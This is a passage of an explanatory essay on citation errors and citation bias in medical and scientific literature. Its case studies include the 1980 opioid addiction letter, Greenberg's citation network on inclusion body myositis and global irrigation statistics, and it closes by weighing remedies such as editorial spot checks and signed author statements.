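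The other references in these reviews also suggest that authors wanted something to cite and were not particular about what. Eighteen of the 94 reviews gave a second source for the scale, and in only nine was it the developers' own report. One review cited a 1999 paper published while the scale was still being developed. Another cited a well-known statistics paper at least ten years older than the scale.

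Copying from earlier reviews probably explains some of the errors, but may not explain most. Stang and colleagues mapped the 1,856 articles that had cited the commentary by October 2017 and found only 486 citations among them, so at least 1,370 of the articles cited none of the others. Their authors could have copied from a paper without citing it, or they could have searched PubMed for the name of the scale and made the same bad guess.

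The reviewers and editors of all 94 papers let the error through. This is less surprising given that 76.7% of reviewers in a survey by Xu and colleagues said they did not thoroughly check references.

### The 1980 letter on opioid addiction

In January 1980 *The New England Journal of Medicine* published a five-sentence letter by Jane Porter and Hershel Jick, "Addiction Rare in Patients Treated with Narcotics". Porter and Jick had examined the files of 39,946 hospital patients, of whom 11,882 had received at least one narcotic. Among patients with no history of addiction, they found four reasonably well documented cases of addiction, about one per 3,000 patients treated. They concluded that addiction was rare in medical patients with no such history, despite the wide use of narcotics in hospitals. They did not report the doses, how long treatment lasted, or how anyone had looked for addiction.

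Later authors used the 1980 letter to reassure doctors about prescribing opioids for chronic pain, often for long periods and outside hospital. *A 1980 Letter on the Risk of Opioid Addiction* (Leung, Macdonald and colleagues, 2017) found that it had been cited 608 times up to March 2017, while 11 other letters that the journal published around the same time had a median of 11 citations. Citations of the 1980 letter rose considerably after the opioid OxyContin came onto the market in the mid-1990s.

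Two reviewers independently judged how each of the 608 articles portrayed the letter. They found that 439 (72.2%) used it to support the claim that people given opioids seldom become addicted, and 491 (80.8%) did not mention that the patients were in hospital. Some went much further, including one that CBS News quotes as stating that pain patients with no history of abuse were "literally at no risk for addiction", although the letter reported four cases.

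Neither percentage is an error rate. The letter did find that addiction was rare in its own patients, so an article that cited it for that finding and described the patients properly made no error. An article that left out the hospital setting might have been criticizing the letter. But the two groups of articles overlap. Their counts, 439 and 491, add up to 930, which is 322 more than the total number of articles, so at least 322 articles (53%) cited the letter as evidence that addiction was rare without mentioning that its patients were in hospital. The number could be as high as 439.

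Anyone could read the letter in a minute, so its title is a more likely cause of the misstatements than its length. The title mentions neither the hospital nor the absence of earlier addiction. An author who relied on the title alone would make exactly the error that Leung and colleagues found most often. So would an author who copied the claim from another paper, or one who read the letter and preferred the stronger version, and we can't tell from the counts which of these happened.

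Leung and colleagues believe that the citations contributed to the North American opioid crisis by easing doctors' fears about addiction. Becker and Fiellin (2017), in *Limited evidence, faulty reasoning, and potential for a global opioid crisis*, think it unlikely that the letter by itself had a profound effect on care, and treat its use as typical of how drug companies and others influenced doctors. Their reading seems safer, because a count of citations can't show what any doctor would have prescribed without them. The maker of OxyContin also misled doctors more directly. In 2007 the company and three of its executives pleaded guilty to federal charges of misleading regulators, doctors and patients about the risk of addiction.

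### Why these audits can't give a general error rate

The 98% quotation error rate for Stang's commentary is nearly six times the pooled rate in medicine. Both numbers can be right, because researchers tend to audit a single paper when they suspect that others misuse it. Stang was checking citations of his own commentary, and Leung and colleagues chose the letter because of its part in the opioid crisis.

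Suppose 1,000 papers are each quoted 50 times, and authors misquote 990 of them 15% of the time and the other ten 90% of the time. The overall error rate is 15.75%, but a researcher who hears about one of the ten and audits it will report a rate close to 90%. Checking more quotations of that paper wouldn't correct the estimate. Reading all 1,250 citing papers would have taught Stang and colleagues much more about one commentary, but nothing about how authors treat other sources. Even a paper chosen at random would be a sample of one, however many citations it had.

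Single-source audits are better evidence about causes because they show whether authors who cite the same paper make the same mistake. Independent slips in reading or editing should produce varied errors, and most authors should still get the main point right. In Stang's sample, nearly all the authors got it wrong in the same direction, which suggests that they took the same shortcut. The paper's title may have misled many of them separately, or they may have repeated an earlier paper's mistake.

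## How does a claim gain authority by being cited again and again?

To see how hundreds of papers together turn a doubtful finding into an accepted fact, someone has to collect all the papers that state the claim and trace the citations they give for it. An audit of a single citation can't show this, because it compares only two texts. In *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, Greenberg (2009) traced a claim about a rare muscle disease this way. He found that the claim owed much of its standing to authors who kept citing the same few supportive papers, and reviews of them, while hardly anyone cited the data against it. Studies of other claims have mostly found a milder bias of the same kind. Some also show how accurate citations can mislead readers.

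### One claim in 242 papers

Inclusion body myositis slowly weakens the muscles, usually in people over 50. The claim is that patients' muscle fibres produce β amyloid, the protein that accumulates in the brain in Alzheimer's disease, and that it injures the fibres. At least 200 articles had presented this as likely or as established fact, and it was guiding research and treatment trials.

Greenberg, a neurologist at Harvard Medical School, searched 766 papers and found 242 that discussed whether β amyloid, or the molecules that cells make it from, was abnormally present in these patients' muscle. He recorded what each paper stated and which papers it cited for the statement. Of the 675 citations, 636 supported the claim, 18 were neutral and 21 were critical. He used these records to build a claim-specific citation network, a map of all the papers stating one claim and the citations they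 give for it. The network leaves out citations made for other reasons, such as crediting a laboratory method, so it is a better guide to a claim's support than ordinary citation counts.

Very little of this literature contained evidence. Greenberg compared ten papers that had looked for the molecules in patients' muscle. Four supported the claim, all from one laboratory. Two of them probably reported mostly the same data without citing each other. The four papers gave little information about how many fibres contained the molecules, and their chemical tests could not clearly distinguish β amyloid from its precursor protein.

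The other six papers weakened or contradicted the claim. Three, from independent laboratories, covered a total of 35 patients. The researchers found no affected fibres in 28 patients and five or fewer in the other seven, although a typical biopsy section contains thousands of fibres. Two others came from the same laboratory as the four supportive papers. They reported that some of the molecules also appeared in regenerating muscle in every other muscle disease tested, so the molecules might not be specific to inclusion body myositis.

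The four supportive papers received 94% of the 214 citations to these ten papers. They averaged about 50 citations each, compared with about two for the six critical papers.

### Bias, amplification and changes of meaning

This lopsided pattern is citation bias. A low opinion of the critical papers' authors can't fully explain it, because two of those papers came from the same laboratory as the popular ones. One of the two reported that invading immune cells produced β amyloid in all inflammatory muscle diseases. Its authors never cited these data again, although they cited other data papers about β amyloid 104 times. Researchers who built animal and cell models of the disease were just as selective. In 17 papers, they cited the data papers 32 times to justify their models, and 31 of those citations went to the four supportive papers.

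Amplification is the growth of a claim's apparent support through citations to papers that contain no data on it. Suppose a review reports one laboratory's finding, and three later papers cite the review for it. Five papers now state the finding, but only one experiment supports it. Greenberg measured amplification by counting citation paths, which are chains of one or more citations leading from one paper to another. Between 1996 and 2007, the number of supportive citations grew sevenfold, while the number of supportive paths grew 777-fold, to 220,553. One review lay on 63% of all the paths in the network, and four reviews by the same research group, none of which presented new data on the claim, accounted for 95%.

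Some authors cited critical data but changed its meaning, which Greenberg calls citation diversion. In his example, one of the critical papers had found neither β amyloid nor its precursor protein in three of five patients, and only in a "few fibres" in the other two. Three later papers cited it as confirmation of the claim. Greenberg concedes that this is "perhaps open to interpretation", since the molecules were found in two patients. But one of the three papers also cited it for a general statement that the precursor protein accumulates in fibres with abnormal cavities, although none of the three patients with such fibres had the protein. Within ten years, the three citations had led to 7,848 supportive citation paths. Reviewers also diverted a citation when they cited Stang's critical commentary in support of the Newcastle-Ottawa Scale.

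Citation transmutation happens when a hypothesis or a hedged figure turns into a fact through citation alone. Greenberg traced the idea that β amyloid builds up before other damage appears, as it must if it causes that damage. One paper with supporting data had suggested that the deposits "may represent early changes" of the disease. A later paper cited it while stating, without any hedge, that the deposits come before the cavities.

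A dead-end citation leads to a source that does not contain the claim. Of 37 citations for the claim that β amyloid comes first, nine (24%) led to papers with nothing about the order of events. One paper stated that "our previous studies demonstrated" the claim and cited three of them. Two had offered it only as a hypothesis, and the third did not mention it.

An auditor who checked these citations one by one could catch diversion, transmutation and dead ends, because all three are quotation errors. The auditor would miss a biased choice of sources, and would also miss most amplification unless they counted secondary quotations as errors. Yet Greenberg attributes the authority of the supportive papers mainly to bias and amplification.

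He also found 17 citations that passed off conference abstracts as full papers. In one case the reference left out "suppl" and the letter A before the page number, which mark an abstract. This error hid the fact that there was no full account of the methods and data for readers to check.

The same citation habits appeared in grant applications. Greenberg asked the US National Institutes of Health for 27 funded proposals on the subject and received nine. Eight of them contained citation bias or claims that had come to be treated as facts through citation alone. Of their 23 citations to data papers, only one acknowledged critical findings, and two presented critical data as support for the claim.

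### Putting the missing citations back

Greenberg next ran a simulation to see whether citation bias could explain why the critical papers lacked authority. He measured authority with a method developed for ranking web pages, which gives every paper an authority score and a hub score. A paper gets a high authority score if papers with high hub scores cite it, and a high hub score if it cites papers with high authority scores. A computer recalculates both scores until they stop changing. In the real network, the ten papers with the most authority all supported the claim. They were four data papers, five papers about animal or cell models, and a review.

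Greenberg simulated a citation network in which every paper that made a statement supporting the claim also cited the equivalent critical findings available at the time. In this network, five of the six critical papers became authorities too. Greenberg concludes that without citation bias, belief in the claim would have been evenly balanced.

The simulation doesn't fully support that conclusion. The authority score depends only on who cites whom, so papers that gain citations from the main hubs are almost bound to score higher. The simulation is reasonable evidence that the missing citations were numerous enough to matter, but it doesn't show what readers would have believed. A doctor who learned that 28 of 35 patients had no affected fibres might have rejected the claim altogether, or decided that the supportive laboratory had used more sensitive tests.

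### Information cascades

Most of the authors who repeated the claim were probably not trying to hide anything. Greenberg suggests that the claim may have spread through an information cascade, in which people adopt the prevailing view instead of relying on their own information. In a simple model of a cascade, sensible people can all reach the same wrong conclusion.

Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and researchers consider it one after another. Each has private evidence that points the right way two times in three. They can see what earlier researchers concluded but not the evidence behind it, and when the evidence for and against is evenly balanced, they follow their own. If the first two accept the claim, a third researcher whose own evidence is against it should still accept it, because the evidence is two to one in favour. The same is true of everyone who follows. The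 agreement of the third and later researchers adds no information, because they would have accepted the claim whatever their own evidence showed.

The first two researchers are both wrong one time in nine (1/3 × 1/3) and both right four times in nine. If they disagree, the next two start again from the same position. The chance that the whole group ends up wrong is therefore

(1/9) / (1/9 + 4/9) = 1/5

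If a hundred such researchers pooled their evidence instead, they would almost never be wrong.

The cascade model fits authors who knew the claim only from reviews, since none of the reviews in Greenberg's network mentioned the critical data, but it does not fit the laboratory that stopped citing its own critical findings, because its members knew about them. Greenberg also points out that authors have incentives to join a cascade, since they need something to write about the cause of a disease and funders want a strong hypothesis based on the existing literature. Negative results are at a further disadvantage because researchers who fail to find something seldom have a reason to keep writing about it.

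In theory, a cascade should collapse once people see good evidence against it. Greenberg doubts that this always happens in medicine. In the 12 years after the critical papers were published, authors in his network left them out, and nobody rebutted them.

### Why a large path count proves little

A total of 220,553 supportive paths sounds overwhelming, but much of it is arithmetic. If paper A cites B and B cites C, there are already three paths: A to B, B to C, and A to C by way of B. Now suppose that each of n papers cites all the earlier ones. Any group of two or more papers, arranged by date, then forms exactly one path. There are 2ⁿ ways to choose a group from n papers, but one of these is the empty group and n of them contain a single paper. The number of paths is therefore

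2ⁿ − n − 1

| Papers, each citing all earlier ones | Citations | Paths |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 10 | 45 | 1,013 |
| 18 | 153 | 262,125 |
| 26 | 325 | 67,108,837 |

Eighteen careful papers, each citing all the earlier ones, would have more citation paths than Greenberg's whole network. If such a set grew from 10 papers to 26, its citations would increase about sevenfold, roughly the growth he found in supportive citations. Its paths would increase about 66,000-fold, far more than the 777-fold rise he found.

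The shares of paths can mislead in the same way. In the ten-paper example, any one paper lies on half of the paths, and any four together account for 94% of them. Greenberg's figures of 63% and 95% look less alarming beside these. In his own network, however, a randomly chosen paper lay on only 2% of the paths and four random papers on 8%, so the reviews were unusually central. But an early review with a thorough reference list might be just as central in a field with no distortion.

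The figure of 7,848 paths that grew from three distorted citations is also easy to misread. It counts routes through the citation network, and can't be a count of authors whom the distortion misled, because Greenberg's network had only 242 papers. *Understanding Main Path Analysis* (Price and Evans, 2025) explains that the number of paths using a particular citation is the number of routes into the citing paper multiplied by the number of routes onward from the cited one. In its example, two routes lead in and two lead out, so four paths use the citation. A few extra citations further up the chain can therefore multiply the total without anyone repeating the original mistake. Someone who cited one of the three distorting papers may also have been relying on other evidence in it.

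Price and Evans study path counting as a way of tracing how innovations develop. They consider it impossible to prove that the method works, partly because some social and institutional influences don't appear in citations. For Greenberg's claim, the split of 94% to 6% is much better evidence of distortion than any of the path counts, because it is a count of single citations.

Even that split comes from one claim. Greenberg chose it because it mattered to patients and many people seemed to accept it, so his study can't show how often claims gain authority in this way. He also worked in the field and had to judge which papers were supportive or critical of the claim. A second investigator checked the extracted text and citations for 17% of the papers, including all those with primary data, but Greenberg accepts that reasonable people may interpret the same text differently. He also did no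 experiments to test whether the claim was true, and a claim can gain authority through bad citation practice and still be correct.

### Two numbers about irrigation

Writers on food and water often state that irrigated farming produces 40% of the world's crops and accounts for 70% of freshwater withdrawals. In *Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support*, Puy, Linga and colleagues (2025) checked both these claims and their citations. They collected 3,693 documents from 1966 to 2024 that either contained one of the claims or had been a source for it. Only about 1.5% of the documents cited for the numbers provided original data.

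Puy and colleagues report that 80% of citation paths for the 40% figure, and 60% for the 70% figure, end without supporting data. For each figure, half of these paths end at documents that do not contain the number. For example, at least six documents cite a 2014 United Nations report on water and energy for the 40% figure, which does not appear in that report. The other half end at documents that state the number without giving data or a source.

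The figure of 60–80% could overstate the share of documents with no route to any data, because the formula in the paper's methods counts documents rather than paths. It divides the number of documents with at least one chain of citations to a given kind of endpoint by the total number of documents. A document that cites both a dead end and a good data source therefore counts towards the dead ends. If it also cites a report that gives the number without a source, it counts twice when the two shares are added together. Puy and colleagues nevertheless call the figures conservative, because another 11% of paths lead to documents they could not obtain.

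The original sources for the 40% figure also give reason for doubt. The oldest in the network, a book by the hydrologist L'vovich, forecast how much of the world's grain, rather than all crops, would need to come from irrigation in 2000. Only one document in the network cites it. The most cited source is Aquastat, a database run by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization. Since 1995, its data on irrigated grain have covered only 47 countries, none in Europe or the Americas, and nearly all the values are carried over from earlier years.

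Puy and colleagues also looked for transmutation and counted changes in both directions. In 9% of paths, authors turned a hedged figure into a definite one, as when a source's "40–45%" became a plain 40%. In about 8%, they added a hedge that the source did not have. Because these changes nearly cancel out, they look more like carelessness than a steady push towards certainty. *Citation accuracy, citation noise, and citation bias* (2025) similarly distinguishes two kinds of error in deciding which papers to cite: bias, which is systematic error in one direction, and noise, which is scatter that appears only when someone analyses many decisions together.

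The irrigation study also confirms that a path count reveals little about the quality of the evidence. Hardly any of the sources in its network contain data, yet the network has far fewer paths than Greenberg's. Authors gave 660 citations for the 40% figure, almost as many as the 675 in Greenberg's network, but these formed a few thousand paths at most. Long chains seldom form because many of the documents mention the figure in the first lines of an introduction, with few citations or none.

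The team recalculated both numbers from the available models and data sets, varying the uncertain inputs over their plausible ranges. Irrigation's share of wheat and maize production came out at 18% to 50%, and its share of water withdrawals at 45% to 90%. The usual figure of 40% for production is therefore towards the top of its range, and about 80% of the simulations fell below it. The usual 70% for withdrawals is, if anything, a little low, since the middle 95% of simulated values ran from 70% to 85%. Neither number is absurd, but authors should give a range with each. Decades of careless citation seem to have done more to hide this uncertainty than to spread a false claim.

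### How common is citation bias?

In 1987, the Danish physician Gøtzsche published what was probably the first demonstration of citation bias in healthcare, which he describes in *Citation bias*. He collected trials comparing anti-inflammatory drugs for rheumatoid arthritis and checked each report's references against the earlier trials it could have cited. In 44 reports, the references favoured the new drug more than the available trials did. They favoured it less in 22 reports, and ten reports had a neutral selection.

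Duyx, Urlings and colleagues (2017), in *Scientific citations favor positive results*, pooled 52 studies of citation bias across the sciences. Authors cited articles with statistically significant results 1.6 times as often as articles without them (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 1.8). They cited articles whose authors explicitly claimed support for their hypothesis 2.7 times as often (2.0 to 3.7). The evidence of this bias was strongest in biomedicine and weakest in the natural sciences.

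Gøtzsche notes that this review, which aimed to cover all the available evidence, missed his 1987 study, even though three of the biomedical studies in the review cited it. The omission is embarrassing but barely weakens the review's conclusion, because the missing study also found citation bias. The European Chemical Industry Council funded the review and has an obvious interest in how people read research on chemical hazards, though it had no role in the design or analysis.

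It is harder to tell why authors favour positive results. Jannot, Agoritsas and colleagues (2013) examined 458 articles on 89 medical research questions and found that significant studies received 2.14 times as many citations as nonsignificant ones. After they adjusted for journal impact factor, the ratio fell to 1.14, a difference that could be due to chance. Gøtzsche objects that the adjustment removes part of the effect being measured. If a significant result helps a paper into a prominent journal, and the journal then brings it citations, the extra citations still come from the result. He is right about the total effect, which is what matters to someone reading the literature. But the adjusted figure suggests that many authors may be citing what they come across in prominent journals, without deliberately picking the results they like.

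In *Selective citation in scientific literature on the human health effects*, Urlings, Duyx and colleagues (2019) mapped citations among 169 papers on bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastic food containers and can linings. They counted a possible citation whenever one paper was available before another was submitted. The papers contained 808 of the 12,432 possible citations, or 6.5%. The share was 8% for studies with significant results and 5% for those without. After adjusting for study design, the team found that the odds of being cited were about 1.5 times as high for studies with significant results.

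Papers on bisphenol A were no more likely to cite studies that matched their own results than studies that didn't. The bias therefore looks like a general preference for positive findings rather than a tendency for each side to cite papers that agree with it. Authorship mattered much more than results. The odds of a citation were five times as high when the two papers shared an author, and about three times as high when the cited paper had an author whom others in the field often cited. Of the 169 papers in the network, 60 were not cited by any of the others. Some self-citation is harmless, since researchers build on their own work and refer to their own methods. Urlings and colleagues did not check what the self-citations were for.

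The evidence of selective citation is weaker in the literature on whether swimming in chlorinated pools contributes to childhood asthma. In *Selective citation in the literature on swimming in chlorinated water* (Duyx, Urlings and colleagues, 2017), papers that supported the hypothesis had 1.8 times the odds of being cited after adjustment for the type of article. Without the adjustment the ratio was 1.4, and chance could explain it. The researchers suggest that the field, with only 36 papers, was small enough for people to know all of it and balanced enough that neither side's work could go unnoticed. Sixteen papers supported the hypothesis, ten did not, and ten were mixed or unclear. Self-citation was as strong as in the bisphenol A literature, with the odds of a citation about five times as high when researchers could cite their own work. One of the two main research groups wrote 12 of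 the papers and supported the hypothesis in 11 of them, while the other group never supported it, so researchers who cited their own work were often also citing papers that shared their position.

Citation bias doesn't always favour positive studies. Gøtzsche describes an analysis of reviews of pneumococcal vaccines in which unsupportive trials were twice as likely to appear as supportive ones. The seven trials from before 1980 were all supportive and six of the seven later ones were not, so the reviewers may just have preferred recent work.

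### When every citation is accurate

*A network analysis of the propagation of evidence* (Leng, 2018) describes a literature in which a reader could check every citation and still be misled about the evidence. Between 1965 and 1968, researchers published four randomized trials of fat-controlled diets for people who had already had a heart attack. The researcher who ran the Oslo trial regarded his results as support for the diet. He had found fewer repeat heart attacks but no significant difference in overall deaths. The researchers who ran the other three trials regarded their results as evidence against such diets. No further trial with full results appeared before 1984, when an expert panel at the US National Institutes of Health recommended eating less saturated fat.

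Leng examined 62 reviews from those years that discussed the trials. Of the 28 that judged the evidence supportive, 23 cited only the Oslo trial. Even if such a review described the Oslo results perfectly, its readers would learn of the one trial in favour but not the three against. Only one of the supportive reviews cited all four trials, compared with six of the 17 that reached no clear conclusion.

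The omissions may not have been deliberate. Leng can't tell whether reviewers already favoured the diet and chose their evidence to match, or knew only the Oslo trial and drew the natural conclusion from it. He suggests that reviewers who found their sources through earlier reviews would have repeated those reviews' omissions, much as the authors in Simkin and Roychowdhury's study copied misprints. The one-sided reviews didn't clearly dominate later opinion. By August 2017, the 28 supportive reviews had received 651 citations in total, and the 17 unsupportive ones 1,017.

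Even an accurate citation of a paper's conclusion can mislead readers if its authors misinterpreted their data. In the swimming pool study, Duyx and colleagues compared each paper's stated conclusions with its asthma results. Authors had interpreted 40% of the negative results as positive, and none of the positive results as negative.

Selective publication can distort the evidence before anyone cites it. *Publication bias and the canonization of false facts* describes an analysis of antidepressant trials registered with the US Food and Drug Administration. Researchers published 37 of the 38 positive trials as positive. Of the 24 negative trials, they published three as negative and five as positive. An author who cited every one of these publications would have 42 positive reports and three negative ones, so 93% of the evidence would look favourable, although only 61% of the 62 trials were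 positive.

Leaving out accurate evidence can also waste the efforts of patients and researchers. Surgeons used the drug aprotinin to reduce bleeding. By the twelfth trial, the estimate of how much it reduced the need for transfusions had settled. Gøtzsche reports that researchers kept running trials, and that the median trial report cited only a fifth of the earlier ones. The largest trial had 1,784 patients, 28 times the median, but only seven of the 44 later reports cited it.

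## Which checks have made quotations in journals more accurate?

Nobody appears to have shown that any check makes quotations in medical journals more accurate. Editing and advice can reduce mistakes in reference lists, such as misspelled names, but the evidence doesn't cover whether sources support the claims they are cited for. Remedies for quotation errors, such as spot checks by editors or signed statements from authors, are still only recommendations.

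### Editing and letters to authors

After accepting a paper, most journals proofread it, fit it to the house style and check its references. *Technical editing of articles before they are published in medical journals*, a Cochrane systematic review by Wager and Middleton, covers 32 studies of whether this editing improves papers. The current version is dated 2021, but Wager and Middleton last searched for studies in 2007. Only three of the 32 studies were randomized trials.

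More intensive editing was associated with fewer errors in references. Two studies found the same association for giving instructions to authors. Neither association proves cause, because journals that take care over references may also attract careful authors. Some of the studies also treated editing as a largely unspecified "package", so other editors couldn't tell which steps to copy.

A bigger problem for quotations is that "errors in references" here probably means bibliographic errors. Cochrane reports quotation errors separately, from surveys of reference accuracy. The median error rate was 38% for bibliographic details and 20% for quotations. The surveys measured how common errors were, but not whether anyone had reduced them.

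A randomized trial suggests that a letter from an editor can do little to make references more accurate. In *Editors impact on improving the accuracy of references*, Fister, Marusic and colleagues randomly assigned 75 consecutive manuscripts accepted by a general medical journal to three groups of 25. The editor-in-chief returned every manuscript for final changes with one of three covering letters. The standard letter did not mention the references. Another added a sentence asking authors to pay special attention to them. The longest added a paragraph on why accurate references matter and a copy of the recommended formats. The researchers then compared 2,035 references, before and after the changes, with the manuscript editor's corrected versions, without knowing which letter the authors had received.

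| Covering letter | Completely accurate, before | Completely accurate, after | No substantive error, before | No substantive error, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 15.1% | 14.6% | 38.1% | 39.3% |
| One-sentence reminder | 15.3% | 15.5% | 46.7% | 49.3% |
| Paragraph and formats | 14.2% | 19.8% | 43.9% | 48.0% |

In this trial, a "substantive" error meant something like a misspelled surname rather than faulty punctuation, so every error in the table is bibliographic. The one-sentence reminder made almost no difference to complete accuracy. The longest letter raised the number of completely accurate references from 100 to 139 out of 702, so four in five still contained a mistake. After adjustment for errors in the original manuscripts, the odds ratio was 19.4, but with a wide confidence interval of 2.65 to 142.

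The improvement in substantive errors could be due to chance (p = 0.12). We would expect this result if authors corrected what they could from the format sheet. They can fix a comma without opening the cited paper, but to fix a surname they have to look it up. Checking whether the paper supports a claim takes far more work than either, so a letter probably wouldn't improve quotations more than it improved substantive errors.

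### Cleaner reference lists, same misquotations

*Den Referenzen Reverenz erweisen* (Mertens and Baethge, 2011) reports a check of *Deutsches Ärzteblatt*, a general medical journal in Germany, by two of its editors and compares the results with earlier audits. The editors took the figures up to 2007 from the Cochrane review and searched for later studies themselves.

| Papers checked | Bibliographic errors | Quotation errors |
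|---|---|---|
| Studies up to 2007 | 38% | 20% |
| Studies from 2008 onwards | 16.4% | 19.7% |
| *Deutsches Ärzteblatt*, 2010 | 8% | 32% |

Bibliographic errors seem to have fallen by more than half, while quotation errors stayed the same. Mertens and Baethge suggest that reference software may explain the fall. Such software can fill in a volume and page number without anyone retyping them, but it doesn't check whether the paper supports the sentence that cites it. This comparison is the closest this literature has to a before-and-after result, but it is loose because the later bibliographic studies covered only 18 journals and their error rates ranged from 7.5% to 59.6%.

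The journal's own figures are consistent with this. Mertens and Baethge credit its low rate of bibliographic errors to extensive editing of manuscripts. They found four small errors in a sample of 50 references, none of which would have stopped a reader from finding the source. But in a separate sample of 50 quotations, they found nine major errors and seven minor ones.

With so few quotations, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 46%, so the journal may have been no worse than others. The raters' agreement was also modest (a weighted kappa of 0.58), and they judged some sources from the abstract, so they may have missed support elsewhere in the paper. But the sample makes it very unlikely that heavy editing had brought misquotation close to zero.

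Mertens and Baethge measured quotation errors at only one point in time, and the journal's editing was not specifically a check on quotations. No journal seems to have published its quotation error rates from before and after it began checking quotations.

### What the recommended remedies would fix

In 2015, Jergas and Baethge collected the remedies that auditors had proposed since the 1980s and warned that they knew of no strong evidence, such as a randomized trial, for any of them. Their 2025 review recommends many of the same remedies and still cites no trial of any. For now, the best way to judge a remedy is by which cause of error it would address.

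| Remedy | Cause it addresses | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Read the full paper | Relying on a title, an abstract or someone else's account | The author misreads it, or a co-author changes the sentence later |
| Cite the original, not a review | Second-hand accounts | The author copies the original's details from the review and never opens it |
| Put each reference beside its claim | New claims slipped in before an old reference | The source may not support even that claim |
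| Use names and years instead of numbers | Citing the wrong paper by accident | The right paper may not support the claim |
| Spot checks by editors and reviewers | Any cause, in the quotations they check | Errors in all the other quotations |
| Signed statement by the authors | Citing papers they haven't read | Honest mistakes, and signing without checking |
| Supply the supporting passage | Citing papers they haven't read, and misplaced references | The passage may mislead out of context |

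Advice to read the source addresses the most obvious cause of wrong quotations, but an editor can't see whether an author has followed it. It also won't help when an author cites a paper for some reason other than to support a claim. Jergas and Baethge suspect that some wrong quotations arise because authors want to credit a colleague, or because a reviewer or editor asked for a particular paper to be cited. Others arise because authors unconsciously read a paper as saying what they would like it to say.

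The rule against secondary quotation could make errors harder to trace. An author who takes a claim from a review might satisfy the journal by replacing the review with the original paper in the reference list. If the review misreported the original, the error would remain, and readers could no longer see where it came from. One auditor of nursing journals argued that journals may also push authors towards secondary sources by asking for recent references. The rule also has exceptions, since a systematic review can support a claim better than any single trial in it.

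Moving a reference next to its claim takes almost no effort, and Jergas and Baethge count it among the measures that journals could introduce immediately. In the earlier example of the blood pressure trial, the co-author who added "and prevents strokes" would have had to put those words after the reference, where they would plainly lack a source.

There is less evidence for other changes of format. Jergas and Baethge suggest that footnotes, common in the humanities, make it harder to get away with a misleading quotation because authors often explain their sources there. They know of no study comparing quotation errors in medicine and the humanities. Some auditors would limit the number of references so that authors can keep track of them, but most audits that tested for a link between the number of references and the error rate found none.

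Editors could also require fewer references by accepting that some statements, particularly in discussion sections, don't need one. Mertens and Baethge wonder whether authors are overburdened by having to document every claim. A looser rule might prevent some of the citations that authors search for late in a project to fill a gap, but it would also leave more claims that readers can't trace.

### How much could a spot check catch?

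Spot checks don't depend on knowing why an error happened, but a small check leaves most errors in place. At the average rates, an article with 62 quotations has about five major errors. If an editor checks five of the 62 at random, the chance of finding at least one major error is

1 − (57/62 × 56/61 × 55/60 × 54/59 × 53/58) = 0.35

Checking ten raises the chance to 60%. But checking five quotations would catch an average of 0.4 major errors and leave 4.6 in the paper. A spot check can therefore make a real difference only if it changes what editors or authors do. The editor might return the whole manuscript for rechecking after finding one bad quotation, or authors might take more care because they expect a check. Nobody has measured either effect.

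Checking quotations is also slow. The two researchers who checked 500 citations in science journals each got through about six a day, if they worked full time. At that speed, one person would need most of a day to check five quotations and two weeks to check all 62. Unpaid reviewers seem unlikely to do this routinely.

### Making authors show their evidence

Asking authors for a signed statement puts the work of checking quotations back on them. In the *BMJ* in 2023, Peoples, Østbye and Yan suggested a written statement on the integrity of quotations. Baethge and Jergas now recommend that editors consider one, because decades of repeating the older advice have not helped.

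The effect of a signed statement would probably depend on its wording. Most of the reviewers who cited Stang's critical commentary as support for the Newcastle-Ottawa Scale could have signed a statement that their quotations were correct, because they presumably believed it. A statement that they had read every cited paper in full would have been harder to sign honestly. But if signing becomes a routine part of submission, people will sign whether or not the statement is true.

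Requests for source material are harder to satisfy without consulting the sources. Wilks and Spivey, in *Views of Reference List Accuracy from Social Work Journal Editors and Authors*, describe a 2000 proposal by Fenton and colleagues that authors submit either the first page or a complete copy of each cited article. A first page shows little more than that the author had access to the article, and it often contains only the title and abstract, which careless authors already rely on. Reviewers given a complete copy still have to find the relevant evidence in it.

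*Against Moral Panic and Citation Fiction* makes a more practical proposal, that authors submit a brief note, separate from the manuscript, explaining how their sources support a few key factual claims. Authors would then be committed to an interpretation, and reviewers would have a small enough job that they might do it. If the note had to include the supporting passage, anyone who cited Stang's commentary in favour of the scale would have had trouble finding one. An author citing the 1980 letter on opioid addiction could have found a passage easily, but a reviewer who read it might have noticed that the patients were in hospital.

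Judging by Baethge's study of psychiatric articles, if authors wrote notes only for claims that were highly important to the paper's message, roughly four errors in five would go undetected, though the errors caught would be those that matter most.

None of these remedies would stop an author from citing only favourable studies. To address this, Mertens and Baethge suggest that writers of ordinary articles explain how they chose their literature, as systematic reviewers do. The explanation would include which databases they searched and whether they relied on original papers or reviews. It might have exposed the gaps in the reviews of fat-controlled diets that cited only the Oslo trial.

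### Do later corrections work?

When a misleading claim gets past these checks, someone can still publish a rebuttal, but later authors may cite the rebuttal as support for the claim. Letrud and Hernes (2019) found that authors often cited papers debunking a myth as if those papers supported it, and the same happened to Stang's commentary.

One study found little evidence that retractions and other editorial notices meaningfully affect citation rates, even though retraction ought to be a more effective check because the journal itself withdraws the paper. Retraction Watch's *Black marks on published papers don't change citation rates, new study finds* describes the study, which compared randomized trials with and without such notices. More than 6,000 articles had cited the trials, over 10,000 times in total. Citations peaked 45 to 65 months after publication and then declined in much the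 same way, whether or not a trial had a notice. This evidence concerns unreliable papers rather than misquoted ones, but it gives some idea of how well authors notice a correction.

The notices had come an average of five years after publication, when many of the citations had already been made and the rate of new ones was about to fall anyway. The researchers told Retraction Watch that this delay made their result unsurprising. The result is good evidence that late notices fail, but much weaker evidence about what a prompt notice could do.

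Lab Manager reports that citations of one respiratory medicine paper, studied by the information sciences professor Jodi Schneider, increased substantially after it was retracted, which is unusual. One likely reason is that the paper was supposedly the first randomized trial on a question that few people had researched, so authors who wanted to cite a trial had few alternatives.

A count of citations after a retraction can also overstate how many authors still rely on the paper. *Assessment of Citations of the Retracted Article by Wakefield et al* examined papers citing the fraudulent 1998 article that linked vaccination to autism. Most cited it negatively, and researchers knew well that it had been discredited, although they often cited it inaccurately. Few retractions are nearly as famous. For the others, the assessment recommends that databases and reference software mark retracted papers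 more clearly, so that authors see the warning without having to look for it.

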